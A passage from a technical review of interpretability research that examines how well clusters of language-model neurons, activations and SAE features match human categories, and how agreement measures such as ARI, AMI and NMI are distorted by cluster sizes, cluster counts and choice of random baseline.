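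Han and colleagues also used regression to predict the neuron overlap between two tasks from the similarity of their prompts and whether they shared a domain. Sharing a domain predicted higher overlap whichever of the four measures of prompt similarity they controlled for. Its coefficient was 0.38 to 0.47 with three of the measures but only 0.14 with SBERT, which suggests that the meaning of the prompts accounts for a good part of the domain effect. None of the measures isolates format. A better test would put physical and social tasks into the same template and spread each domain over several templates.

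In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) ran a test of this sort for arithmetic and language. They gave five models the same expressions, such as 2 * 1 + 3, and asked them either to calculate the answer or to write the expression out in words. The models used different circuits for these two tasks, but similar circuits for calculating with numerals and with number words. Circuits for working out the structure of a sentence also differed from those for working out which part of an expression to calculate first. The task therefore mattered more than the wording, which makes the language and formal reasoning clusters more credible. Kisako and colleagues didn't study physical or social reasoning, where the template problem is most serious.

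### Scoring modules without comparing partitions

Some researchers evaluate modules against human categories without an agreement index. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, divided the neurons of three Qwen2.5 models into 5 to 20 modules and assigned each text to the module it activated most distinctively. They also trained a linear classifier to predict each text's human label, such as mathematics, coding or translation, from the average activation the text produced in each module.

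The classifier was right about 82% of the time with 15 or 20 modules, and 78% to 80% of the time with 20 modules from k-means, so the new method is only a little better by this standard. This accuracy shows that the modules jointly carry information about the human labels, but not that modules and labels correspond one to one. The classifier can combine several modules to recognise one category, and one module can help with several categories. Accuracy also rises with the number of modules (it was between 54% and 63% with five), whereas an ARI would eventually fall as the modules split the categories.

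Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, grouped SAE features by how they respond to different tasks. They chose the number of groups without reference to the number of human categories, using a score that combined the quality of the clusters with how well and how distinctly people could describe them. The score peaked at 270 groups, but they tried no more than 300, so a larger number might have scored higher. Suppressing the groups they had linked to a capability reduced the probability of correct answers more than suppressing unrelated groups did. However, they had based those links partly on the effects of interventions, so the test isn't fully independent of them.

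### What ablation adds to an agreement score

The ARI shows that tasks in a domain tend to share the neurons estimated to be important for them. Ablation tests whether interfering with those neurons disrupts the tasks. For each of the 2,070 ordered pairs of different tasks, Han and colleagues overwrote the first task's top neurons while the model performed the second, using activations from the second task's alternative prompt.

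| Domain whose neurons they replaced | Accuracy lost on tasks in the same domain | Accuracy lost on tasks in other domains | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | 0.5% | 0.006 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% | < 0.0001 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% | 0.021 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% | 0.074 |

The breakdown by domain is more informative than the overall figures of 25.9% and 2.5%. The 25.9% average gives every pair of tasks equal weight, so formal reasoning dominates it. Giving the four domains equal weight would reduce it to 19.1%. Social reasoning has the weakest effect, and the difference isn't statistically significant across the six models, although it is in Qwen2.5-32B when tested by itself. A single ARI for all four domains doesn't show how the effect varies between them.

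The size of the effect also depends on the method. Replacing activations with those from the alternative prompt pushes the model towards the wrong answer. When Han and colleagues instead replaced them with average values in Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy within domains fell by only 1.8% to 8.0%. It still fell more within domains than between them, so this pattern depends less on the method than the size of the drop does.

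Ablation isn't entirely separate evidence, because attribution patching estimates the effect of this same replacement. If two tasks share important neurons, replacing one task's neurons should harm the other. The experiment does check that the estimate works and measures how much the shared neurons matter for behaviour. It shows only that the model needs the neurons, not that they are enough to do the task. Cross-task faithfulness, used by Hanna and colleagues, tests whether they are enough.

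The ablation results could also test the clusters, using tasks that the clustering placed outside their human domain. Suppose a physical reasoning task fell into the formal cluster. If replacing the neurons of formal tasks harmed performance on it more than replacing those of other physical tasks, the cluster would describe the model better than the human category does. Han and colleagues have the measurements for this comparison but report results only by human domain.

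Bhandari and colleagues tried a different intervention, fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task. They grouped the weight matrices into communities and trained only the community whose skills best fitted a given question set. This gave no better accuracy than training a random selection of the same size, and training all the matrices worked best. However, the random selections replaced each matrix with one of the same type only one or two layers away, which may have had much the same function. With 100 validation questions, the standard error of an accuracy figure can reach five percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a modest advantage. Fine-tuning also tests where a model most easily learns something new, which may not be where it uses what it has already learned.

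## Do clusters of learned features or activations match human categories?

Language models' activations group everyday nouns in moderate agreement with human categories, with an AMI of about 0.3 to 0.6 at the best-matching layer. There is much less evidence for SAE features. Li and colleagues' result of 954 standard deviations compares two machine-made partitions and probably corresponds to an AMI of only about 0.06.

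### Everyday words

Shani and colleagues took their nouns from three sets of psychology norms: 48 items in 8 categories (Rosch, 1973), 552 in 10 categories (Rosch, 1975) and 449 in 18 categories (McCloskey and Glucksberg, 1978). They put each item into a neutral sentence such as "This is a robin." and recorded its activations at every layer, averaging over tokens if the item had several. They then ran k-means on each layer's activations and measured the AMI between the clusters and the human categories.

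At each model's best layer, the AMI averaged about 0.55, compared with 0.516 for the twelve features with two strays. Model size mattered little for English words. BERT-large, a 2018 model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, at least as high as the scores of models a hundred times larger. BERT is an encoder, which reads a whole sentence at once, whereas most current language models are decoders, which predict text from left to right. Encoders also did better in a smaller comparison of models with similar training data.

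The match develops during training. Shani and colleagues tested 57 saved versions of one model, OLMo-7B, and found that the AMI rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps, then improved slowly. They used the same words and sentence to test every version, so differences in the input can't explain the rise.

The norms deliberately include poor examples, so a perfect score would not be the right target. Rosch's bird category includes bats, and McCloskey and Glucksberg's clothing category includes band-aids. A model that sensibly separated bats from birds would score lower for it.

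### Conflicting figures for words without context

Shani and colleagues also clustered static embeddings, the fixed vectors that a model stores for its tokens. They report a mean AMI of about 0.45 for these in the text, but the highest value in their table of static scores is 0.29, for the encoder DeBERTa on the 1975 words, and most values are below 0.15. Some of the table's normalised mutual information scores are also negative, which is impossible, and many are lower than the AMI for the same clustering, which can't happen if both use the same normalisation.

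A later replication, *Beyond a Bag of Features* by Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, supports the lower figures. It used the same words with eight models and found static AMIs between 0.06 and 0.12. At the best layer, the AMIs ranged from 0.30 to 0.49, somewhat below the original study's average of 0.55. Part of that gap may come from the method, because the replication used k-medoids, a relative of k-means that works from pairwise distances. It also normalised the AMI by the larger entropy, which can only lower a positive score.

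The sentence therefore seems to matter a lot, even though "This is a" gives almost no information about robins. This may be because models split many of these words into pieces, with an average of 1.65 to 2.35 tokens per item. The static vector for a split word is the average of its fragments, while later layers can combine the fragments into a word. But Shani and colleagues found no correlation between token counts and their results, so this can't be the whole explanation.

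They also conclude that all the models match human categories significantly better than chance, even with static embeddings. But at least two of the AMIs for static embeddings in the table are slightly negative, and a positive AMI can be statistically significant even when the match is weak. If the groups are about equally large, shuffling the labels gives AMIs with a standard deviation of about 0.005 for 552 words in ten categories and roughly 0.05 for 48 words in eight. Llama 3 8B scored 0.037 on the larger set, which is about seven standard deviations above zero but hardly a match. Its score of 0.029 on the smaller set is well within the range of shuffled labels.

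### Typical and untypical members

Two models can have the same AMI even if one treats the robin as a central example of a bird and the other doesn't. Shani and colleagues tested typicality separately by correlating people's ratings of how typical each item is with the cosine similarity between the item's vector and the category's.

The typicality correlations were weak for most models. With static embeddings, BERT-large reached 0.25 to 0.38 on the three sets of norms, while most decoders stayed below 0.15. Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word a single vector, did better, at 0.35 to 0.44. The layers with the highest AMI usually had lower typicality correlations than the static embeddings. For BERT-large on the 48 words, the correlation was 0.38 with static embeddings and −0.12 at the layer with the highest AMI. A researcher who chooses a layer by its AMI may therefore get one that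 separates categories well but represents their internal structure poorly.

Shani and colleagues draw a broader conclusion, that language models compress concepts more aggressively than people do. They base it on a score that adds the cost of describing the clusters to the spread within them:

$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \beta \, \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c \in C}\sum_{i \in c} \lVert e_i - \bar{e}_c \rVert^2 .$$

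Here $X$ is the set of items, $C$ the clustering, $e_i$ an item's vector and $\bar{e}_c$ the average vector of cluster $c$. Lower values mean more efficient compression, and the k-means clusters had lower values than the human categories.

This comparison favours the model's clusters. K-means looks for the clusters with the smallest spread, which is the second term of the formula. That spread is measured in the model's own vector space, where the human categories were not designed to be compact. With the same number of groups, k-means should have less spread than almost any other grouping, even one that matched the model's knowledge of birds and furniture perfectly well. The first term is the entropy of the cluster sizes, so uneven clusters can also improve the k-means score. A fairer test would need a space built from human similarity judgements, where the human categories had the same advantage.

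### Words compared by their SAE features

People can often interpret individual SAE features, so these features might reveal human categories more clearly than raw activations do. Bolik and colleagues tested this by listing the SAE features active on each word and measuring the overlap between two words' lists with the Jaccard index. They clustered the words once by this overlap and once by the cosine similarity of their raw activations, then compared the two AMI scores.

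| Model | Raw, static | SAE overlap, static | Raw, best layer | SAE overlap, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.107 | 0.029–0.056 | 0.471 | 0.379–0.463 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.122 | 0.009–0.098 | 0.488 | 0.391–0.470 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.124 | 0.014–0.073 | 0.438 | 0.367–0.466 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.112 | 0.003–0.044 | 0.441 | 0.357–0.461 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.102 | 0.006–0.053 | 0.397 | 0.271–0.444 |
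| GPT-2 Small | 0.065 | 0.012–0.021 | 0.304 | 0.217–0.218 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.060 | 0.017–0.023 | 0.429 | 0.295–0.297 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.107 | 0.010 | 0.311 | 0.289 |

The ranges cover different types of SAE for the same model, with 35 cases in all. With static embeddings, SAE overlap scored below the raw vectors in every case. At the best layer, it scored above them in only 4 of the 35. *Beyond a Bag of Features* concludes that SAE feature sets don't recover human categories more faithfully than raw activations.

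That conclusion is fair overall, but all four exceptions come from the three largest Gemma models and involve the SAEs with the most active features (a target of 60 to 150 per token). Across the five Gemma models, these SAEs had an average AMI of 0.449 with 16,000 features and 0.444 with 262,000, compared with 0.447 for raw activations. The SAEs with only 10 to 20 active features averaged about 0.38. With so few active features, the Jaccard index can take few distinct values, so many pairs of words look equally similar. The lowest scores for Gemma 3 27B, 0.275 and 0.271, come from SAEs that exist only for some layers, which gave them fewer chances to reach a high maximum.

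The test also switches from activations to SAE features and, at the same time, from graded values to a record of which features are on or off. Computing cosine similarity on the feature strengths would show whether the loss comes from the SAE or from discarding those strengths.

SAE overlap did no better on typicality. Its correlations with human ratings were around zero in most categories, with crime as the main exception. Its rankings were closer to those from the same layer's raw activations, so the feature sets reflect similarity in the model's activations more than similarity as people judge it.

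A further experiment by Bolik and colleagues suggests one reason. They added adjectives to nouns, turning "shovel" into "yellow shovel", and checked which features stayed active on the noun. Typically 20% to 60% of the noun's features disappeared, even though a yellow shovel is still a shovel, and more disappeared as the number of adjectives grew. By contrast, in artificial data built from independent features, sufficiently wide SAEs mostly kept the expected features when two were combined. If an adjective that leaves the noun's category unchanged alters its active features this much, the overlap between two words' features may depend heavily on details of the sentence unrelated to their category.

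### The size of the effect behind 954 standard deviations

Li and colleagues clustered SAE features directly in two ways, first by which features fire together and then by the similarity of their directions. In the published version, they report a figure of 954 standard deviations but not the AMI or the number of clusters behind it. Both can be estimated.

For two unrelated partitions with $K$ groups each, $2nI$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $(K-1)^2$ degrees of freedom, where $I$ is the mutual information in nats (units based on natural logarithms). The standard deviation of $I$ under shuffling is therefore about

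$$\sigma_I \approx \frac{K-1}{\sqrt{2}\,n} .$$

With 16,000 features and two clusters, this is 0.000044 nats. If the groups are equally large, the entropy of each partition is $\ln 2 = 0.693$, and dividing by it gives a standard deviation of 0.000064 for the AMI. A result 954 standard deviations above zero then needs an AMI of only 0.061. The same calculation gives other values for more clusters:

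| Clusters in each partition | AMI needed for 954 standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.061 |
| 3 | 0.077 |
| 10 | 0.165 |

The plots in the first version of Li and colleagues' paper suggest two clusters. The scale on the histogram of AMI values runs from 0 to 0.06, which rules out ten clusters. A companion histogram shows how accurately a classifier could predict a feature's co-firing cluster from its direction. Its scale starts at 0.5, the accuracy of guessing between two clusters. With three clusters, random directions would score about 0.33.

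If both partitions split the features into equal halves, an AMI of 0.061 would mean that about 64% of the features were on matching sides, compared with 50% by chance. The ARI would be about 0.08. A feature's direction would therefore be a poor guide to which features it fires with. The same 64% agreement among 160 features would be only about ten standard deviations above chance.

The number of clusters doesn't seem to be the main problem. Li and colleagues also plotted the AMI for more clusters, up to about a thousand, and the AMI axis is marked only to 0.2, which suggests the scores stayed low.

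Judging by the scale of its histogram, the classifier predicted the co-firing cluster with an accuracy of roughly 0.8. That was 74 standard deviations above the result for random directions. The classifier learns from the co-firing labels, so it can use whichever combination of dimensions separates them. Spectral clustering doesn't use those labels and may produce a different division. The features' directions therefore contain more information about co-firing than the agreement between the two partitions suggests. The classifier's result is the stronger relationship in practice, even though the agreement between the partitions was 954 standard deviations above chance.

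Li and colleagues compared the clusters with human categories only after forming them. They ran 10,000 documents through the model and recorded, for each block of 256 tokens, which cluster had the largest share of its features active. They then grouped the blocks by document type. With three clusters, one was most active on code and mathematics, another on scientific papers, and the third on short texts and dialogue such as chat messages and parliamentary proceedings.

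These descriptions are plausible, but Li and colleagues report no score for how well the clusters match the document types. They could have computed one from a table counting blocks by winning cluster and document type. The score would need a baseline, because even a random division of the features produces a winning cluster for every block, and the winners might differ somewhat between code and prose. Repeating the procedure with shuffled clusters would show how close a match random clusters produce.

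### Texts grouped by the features they activate

SAE features can also be used to cluster documents. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) fed texts to Llama 3.3 70B and recorded which of an SAE's 65,536 features became active anywhere in each text. They measured the overlap between texts' active features with the Jaccard index, then grouped the texts using spectral clustering.

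The researchers could also choose which property the clusters followed by keeping only features whose descriptions resembled a chosen phrase. They tested this on 960 synthetic news paragraphs that varied in topic, sentiment, time frame and writing style. With the relevant features selected, the clusters matched each of these four properties more precisely than clusters from ordinary text embeddings, which grouped the paragraphs by topic whichever property the researchers wanted.

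If topic and sentiment vary independently, a clustering that matches topic perfectly will have an ARI close to 0 with sentiment, even if the model represents sentiment well.

Selecting the features also changes what a good match can show. The researcher names a human category, keeps the features whose descriptions fit it, and then finds clusters that reflect it. A match is then evidence that the descriptions are accurate and that the model has the relevant features, but not that the features would fall into those groups without that selection.

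For texts without known categories, Jiang and colleagues instead had a language model describe each cluster, then had a language model assign every text to a cluster using only the descriptions. Each cluster's score was the share of its texts that were assigned back to it. On 1,000 worked solutions to school mathematics problems, features related to step-by-step reasoning produced three clusters that differed in how the solutions were written. For example, some solutions used "first" and "then", while others used "so" and "since". These clusters scored 0.75, 0.55 and 0.73. Ordinary embeddings grouped the solutions by the subject of the problem, such as money or time, and those clusters scored 0.94, 0.42 and 0.98.

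These scores measure whether a cluster is easy to describe, which it can be without matching any category that people already use.

Jiang and colleagues caution that SAEs, unlike ordinary text embeddings, aren't optimised to measure similarity. Two similar texts therefore don't have to activate the same features. If an SAE has split a concept into several narrow features, two texts about that concept may activate different ones, and the Jaccard index will count no overlap. This could also contribute to the modest results for single words.

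### Earlier work on BERT

Researchers were clustering activations before SAEs became common. *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (2022) used hierarchical clustering to form 1,000 groups of words at each layer. It treated each occurrence of a word in a sentence separately, so the same word could appear in several clusters with different meanings. Forming 1,000 groups was a compromise to limit both clusters of more than 1,000 tokens and clusters with fewer than five different words. Some groups matched none of the predefined human concepts.

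*Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (2022) also used 1,000 clusters and counted a cluster as aligned with a human concept if they matched by at least 90%. The concepts included word endings, capitalisation, position in the sentence, and grammatical and semantic classes. Classifiers built on BERT labelled the grammatical and semantic classes, so for these the paper compared clusters with another neural network's predictions of the human categories.

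A threshold like this is easy to understand, and it shows which clusters match which concepts, which a single AMI score doesn't show. But it doesn't account for how common a label is. If a label applies to 80% of all words, a random group of ten words has a 38% chance of containing at least nine with that label. For a label that applies to 5% of words, the chance is practically zero. Small clusters can therefore match common labels by luck, while a match with a rare label is strong evidence even without a formal correction.

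The threshold also ignores splitting, so a human category scattered over fifty pure clusters counts as fifty successes. That may be reasonable for finding out what individual clusters mean, but it doesn't show that the network keeps the category together.

*Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) later used the same clustering procedure to find concepts that explain what a model does with a text. It also clustered the special token that stands for a whole sentence in classification tasks. These explanations require only that people can make sense of the words in the clusters, not that the clusters match a list of human categories.

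### Pair counting or mutual information?

Shani and colleagues, Bolik and colleagues, and Li and colleagues all used the AMI, but only Shani and colleagues also reported a pair-counting index, the ARI. *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* instead used its 90% threshold, and Jiang and colleagues judged their clusters of unlabelled texts by how well a language model could reassign the texts.

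Shani and colleagues say that the ARI largely followed the same trends as the AMI. In their table of static scores it is usually lower, sometimes by a wide margin:

| BERT-large, static embeddings | AMI | ARI |
|---|---|---|
| Rosch, 1973 | 0.201 | 0.113 |
| Rosch, 1975 | 0.273 | 0.222 |
| McCloskey and Glucksberg, 1978 | 0.159 | 0.063 |

The gap can be much larger when the number of clusters differs from the number of human categories. Suppose an algorithm divides a large set of words with 50 equally common labels into 1,000 equal clusters, each containing only one label. The AMI would be about 0.72 and the ARI about 0.09.

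The AMI of about 0.55 for words therefore can't be compared with the ARI of 0.78 that Han and colleagues found for tasks. Even with the same index, the scores wouldn't be comparable, because one study grouped about a thousand nouns into as many as 18 categories and the other grouped 46 tasks into four.

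## How do cluster sizes and the number of clusters distort the score?

A clustering can merge ten of eleven human categories and still have an ARI of 0.97 if the eleventh is much larger than the rest. This is because the ARI counts pairs of items, and a group of $s$ items contains roughly $s^2/2$ pairs. A category ten times as large as another therefore has about a hundred times as many pairs.

### One large category and ten small ones

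Suppose 1,000 SAE features fall into one human category of 900 and ten categories of 10 each. The large category contains 404,550 pairs, and the ten small ones contain 450 pairs in total. A "merged" clustering keeps the large category whole but puts all ten small ones into a single cluster. A "halved" clustering recovers every small category exactly but splits the large one into two clusters of 450 features each.

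| | Clusters | ARI | NMI | AMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged | 2 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Halved | 12 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

A researcher looking for distinct concepts would probably prefer the halved clustering, which makes only one mistake. But that mistake separates 202,500 pairs that belong together, while the merged clustering wrongly joins only 4,500. The two information-based measures also rank the merged clustering higher, though by a much smaller margin.

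Warrens and van der Hoef show how this works by breaking the ARI down into scores for individual groups. For category $j$, take the share of its pairs that are also together in the clustering, and correct it for chance:

$$a_j = \frac{s_j - M_1/M}{1 - M_1/M}, \qquad s_j = \sum_i \binom{n_{ij}}{2} \bigg/ \binom{n_{\cdot j}}{2} .$$

This score is 1 if the clustering keeps the category whole. For cluster $i$, a matching score $b_i$ uses the share of the cluster's pairs that have the same label, with $M_2/M$ as the chance level. It is 1 if the cluster is pure. The two corrected Wallace proportions are averages of these scores, weighted by pairs:

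$$A = \sum_j \frac{\binom{n_{\cdot j}}{2}}{M_2}\, a_j, \qquad B = \sum_i \frac{\binom{n_{i\cdot}}{2}}{M_1}\, b_i, \qquad \text{ARI} = \frac{2AB}{A+B} .$$

In the halved clustering, every cluster is pure, so $B = 1$. The ten small categories each score 1, but together they carry 0.1% of the weight in $A$. The large category scores 0.158 and carries the rest, so $A$ is 0.159 and the ARI is 0.27.

Warrens and van der Hoef also write the ARI as a single average of all the $a_j$ and $b_i$, weighted by their pair counts. That version is exact only when $M_1 = M_2$, as in their artificial examples. For the halved clustering it would give 0.44.

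One of those examples has 56 items in two groups of 20 and two groups of 8. If the clustering recovers the large groups perfectly and mixes the small ones evenly, the ARI is 0.90. If it instead recovers the small groups and mixes the large ones, the ARI is 0.36, even though the large groups are only 2.5 times the size of the small ones.

They also clustered 336 proteins from the bacterium *E. coli*, which biologists sort into eight classes by location in the cell. The largest class has 43% of the proteins but 67% of the weight in $A$. K-means with four clusters had an ARI of 0.73. Two classes contained only two proteins each, and the clustering separated both pairs, giving each class a score of −0.47. These low scores had practically no effect on the total.

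Clusters of activations can be far more uneven than this. In BERT, for example, they could range from a handful of words to more than 1,000 tokens. A cluster of 1,000 tokens has about 50,000 times as many pairs as a cluster of five, so the contents of the smaller one have almost no effect on the ARI. A group can also be large because an SAE has learned many near-copies of one feature, which add no new concept.

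### When the largest category is "other"

If the 900 features in the example are all labeled "other" because nobody can identify them, the ARI of 0.97 mainly shows that the clustering separates features people can interpret from those they can't. The score gives almost no information about the ten named concepts, which the clustering failed to separate.

Dropping the "other" features reverses the result. On the remaining 100 features, the merged clustering has a single cluster and an ARI of 0, while the halved clustering matches the categories perfectly and has an ARI of 1. A paper should report the score both with and without "other", because the score without it can't show whether unidentified features have ended up in the named clusters.

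Microscopists have a similar problem with background points, which belong to no cluster. *Enhanced Spatial Clustering of Single-Molecule Localizations with Graph Neural Networks* (2024) uses simulated data with many such points. One method found the correct 20 clusters but assigned 20% of the background to them and 10% of the clustered points to the background. Its ARI was 0.62, and a version of the ARI that weights all groups equally gave 0.67. A second method had nearly the same AMI as the first (0.67 against 0.70) but scored only 0.47 on the equally weighted ARI. The paper concludes that the ordinary ARI mostly reflects how well a method separates clustered points from background points, rather than how well it recovers the small clusters.

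### What should the random clusterings have in common?

The permutation model keeps cluster sizes fixed, while k-means fixes only the number of clusters and determines their sizes from the data. Gates and Ahn, in *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity*, argue that the baseline should reflect this difference.

For independent random partitions, the expected Rand index has the form

$$E[R] = pq + (1-p)(1-q),$$

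where $p$ is the chance that two items share a cluster and $q$ the chance that they share a human category. The models differ in how they set $p$:

| Random clusterings | $p$ | For many items |
|---|---|---|
| Same cluster sizes (permutation) | $M_1/M$ | unchanged |
| Same number of clusters, $K$ | $S(n-1,K)/S(n,K)$ | about $1/K$ |
| All partitions | $B_{n-1}/B_n$ | about $(\ln n)/n$ |

$S(n,K)$ is the number of ways to divide $n$ items into $K$ groups, and $B_n$ is the number of ways to divide them into any number of groups. In the fixed-number model, each division that puts items 1 and 2 together comes from dividing all the items except item 1 into $K$ groups, then adding item 1 to the group that contains item 2. There are $S(n-1,K)$ ways to do this, so the fraction of divisions that put the two items together is $S(n-1,K)/S(n,K)$.

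A comparison is two-sided if both partitions vary at random and one-sided if the reference stays fixed. Gates and Ahn recommend the one-sided form, with $q = M_2/M$, for human categories because these don't change between runs of an algorithm. The two forms are identical under the permutation model.

The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose 100 features belong to ten categories of 10, and two algorithms each produce five clusters. The first merges six categories into one cluster of 60 and keeps the other four intact. The second splits every category in half and builds five clusters of 20, each made of one half from each of four categories.

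| One-sided ARI | Same sizes | Same number | All partitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six categories merged, four intact | 0.27 | −0.19 | −1.55 |
| Every category halved and mixed | 0.19 | 0.21 | −0.70 |

The clustering that never splits a category has the higher score under the permutation model and the lower score under the other two models. Random divisions of 100 items into five groups usually have groups of similar size. They separate most pairs, as the human categories do, so their Rand index is high. The clustering with the cluster of 60 compares poorly with them because it joins too many pairs. Random draws from all partitions separate even more pairs, because they typically have nearly 30 groups.

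Gates and Ahn found the same sensitivity in real data. They ran k-means 400 times on 1,797 images of handwritten digits, with ten clusters each time. The cluster sizes varied widely, and most runs changed rank when a one-sided, fixed-number baseline replaced the permutation model. They also examined hierarchical clusterings of tissue samples from 35 cancer studies. Seven of these scored above 0 with the permutation model and below 0 with the fixed-number model, and three did the opposite.

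They conclude that in the seven studies, a researcher using the permutation model would wrongly believe that the method had beaten chance. This conclusion is too strong if it means that the clusters are unrelated to the tissue types. The merged clustering above scores −0.19 even though four of its five clusters each match a category perfectly. In another experiment, they assigned 1,000 items to clusters at random and gradually made the cluster sizes more uneven. The permutation score stayed near 0 but the fixed-number score fell, so uneven sizes alone can produce a negative score.

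The permutation model is the better choice for testing whether clusters and human categories are associated, because it keeps the cluster sizes fixed and varies only which items belong to each cluster. The fixed-number model is better for judging whether an algorithm's whole output, including its cluster sizes, is closer to the reference than an arbitrary division into $K$ groups. Neither model produces clusterings like those k-means would return on data without structure. Gates and Ahn acknowledge that other distributions could represent real clusterings better.

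Researchers who build a null distribution from their own results should check that the correction still works. Lippitt and colleagues show that it can fail when the null model depends on the observed data. In one of their examples, the adjusted index can never rise above 0, so its average is below 0 when it should be exactly 0. In another, the standardised score is 0 whatever the data.

### When to prefer the ARI or the AMI

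The two indices give large groups different amounts of extra weight. Romano and colleagues, in *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures*, show that both belong to one family. In simplified form, each can be written as

$$\frac{\sum_{i,j} f(n_{ij}) - E}{\tfrac12\left(\sum_i f(n_{i\cdot}) + \sum_j f(n_{\cdot j})\right) - E},$$

where $E$ is the average of the first sum under shuffling. The ARI uses $f(x) = x^2$ and the AMI uses $f(x) = x \ln x$. A cell of 900 items therefore counts 8,100 times as much as a cell of 10 in the ARI, but only 266 times as much in the AMI.

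The AMI also gives more credit for pure clusters. One of their examples has 150 items in three categories of 50:

| | Contents of the three clusters | In the right place | ARI | AMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pure cluster | (50, 0, 0), (0, 44, 6), (0, 6, 44) | 138 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| No pure cluster | (48, 1, 1), (1, 46, 3), (1, 3, 46) | 140 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

The ARI favours the clustering with two more items in the right place, and the AMI favours the one with a pure cluster.

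Romano and colleagues advise using the ARI when the reference has large groups of equal size, and the AMI when its groups are uneven in size and some are small. They reason that small categories are easily missed, so identifying them precisely matters more. A pure cluster may cover only a fraction of a large category.

Following Romano and colleagues' advice would mean using the AMI for most sets of human concepts, since the concepts are rarely equal in size. But in the example with 1,000 features, the AMI still scores the merged clustering higher (0.73 against 0.63), because it also gives large groups more weight, though less than the ARI does. *FastAMI* (2023) points out that the AMI takes too long to compute for large datasets with many small clusters, where Romano and colleagues would recommend it, and estimates the chance level by random sampling instead.

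### Why normalised mutual information rewards too many clusters

Suppose 100 features are divided equally among ten categories, and a clustering puts each feature in its own cluster. This clustering contains no information about how the features are related, so its ARI and AMI are both 0, but its NMI is 0.67.

Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023), in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, trace such results to two faults. The first is that ordinary mutual information ignores the length of the message needed to send the contingency table. It measures how much shorter a message listing the human labels becomes if the recipient already knows the clusters, but the recipient also needs the table to use them. With one item per cluster, the table is simply the list of labels, so nothing has been saved. Their preferred measure, reduced mutual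 information, subtracts the length of the message needed to send the table.

The other fault is that NMI usually divides the mutual information by the average entropy of the two partitions, which depends on the clustering being evaluated. One clustering can therefore have more mutual information with the human categories than another but a lower NMI. Jerdee and colleagues instead divide by the entropy of the human categories, which is the same for every clustering.

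Dividing ordinary mutual information by the entropy of the reference changes the order in the example with 1,000 features. The merged clustering scores 0.59 and the halved one scores 1. But every pure clustering scores 1, including one with a cluster for each item. Jerdee and colleagues therefore recommend the new divisor only together with the subtraction. In their tests, the new divisor alone gave even worse results than the usual NMI, whose divisor at least penalises very fine clusterings.

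They tested the measures on artificial networks of 200 to 51,200 nodes with known communities. Two of the algorithms maximised modularity, one in its standard form and the other with a setting that favours small communities. In many networks, the small-community version found far too many groups, yet NMI mostly ranked it above the standard version. Reduced mutual information ranked the standard version higher. NMI also gave positive scores to the small-community version on networks whose structure was too weak for any method to detect.

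The AMI gave results similar to the reduced measure in these tests. Jerdee and colleagues still object to its baseline, because most shuffles spread the items almost evenly over the contingency table, while real clusterings tend to produce uneven ones. This seems less serious than the errors caused by using no correction. Even the documentation for scikit-learn's *normalized_mutual_info_score* suggests the AMI as a possible alternative.

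The bias matters most when a researcher uses the score to choose the number of clusters. Romano and colleagues generated random partitions of 100 items into 2 to 10 groups and picked whichever best matched a reference with four groups. Because the partitions were random, each number of groups should have been picked equally often, but uncorrected NMI strongly favoured ten. The AMI reduced this bias, and the ARI nearly removed it.

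### A fine clustering of coarse categories

Chance correction doesn't remove the penalty for splitting. Take a large set of features in ten equal categories and divide each category into several equal clusters, without ever mixing two categories:

| Clusters per category | ARI | NMI | Homogeneity | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.74 | 1 | 0.59 |
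| 10 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.43 |

Homogeneity is $I/H(V)$, the fraction of the uncertainty about an item's category that goes away once you know its cluster. Completeness is $I/H(U)$, the fraction of the uncertainty about an item's cluster that goes away once you know its category. NMI is the harmonic mean of the two. In a set this large, the AMI is nearly equal to the NMI.

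For $k$ equal categories with $m$ clusters each, the ARI is

$$\frac{2(k-1)}{k(m+1)-2},$$

which is close to $2/(m+1)$ when there are many categories. An ARI of 0.17 could therefore come from ten pure clusters per category or from the right number of badly mixed ones. The pure clusters might even match a finer level of the same taxonomy.

The number of clusters can change the score a lot. In *CAESAR* (2026), Bacry, Devaux and Jardin clustered 7,600 news articles on four topics, using vectors from a language model. One of their baselines, FINCH, links each item to its nearest neighbour and merges the resulting groups step by step, which gives a series of partitions from fine to coarse. When they used the silhouette score to choose a partition, the NMI was 0.336 and the ARI only 0.076. When they kept the same vectors and hierarchy but chose the partition whose number of clusters was closest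 to four, the NMI rose to 0.496 and the ARI to 0.422.

Bacry and colleagues don't report how many clusters the silhouette score selected, but we can estimate the number roughly from their accuracy figure. They matched each topic to at most one cluster, and only 4.5% of the articles were in the cluster matched to their topic. If the clusters were pure and equally large, there would have been about 90 of them. Another method, EVoC, had almost the same NMI on these articles (0.362) but four times the ARI (0.306).

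Their own method, CAESAR, first retrains the space so that neighbouring items move closer together, then applies FINCH. It found nearly the right number of clusters on all four datasets, but the gap between NMI and ARI still varied a lot:

| Dataset | Human categories | Clusters found | NMI | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (articles) | 4 | 5 | 0.615 | 0.583 |
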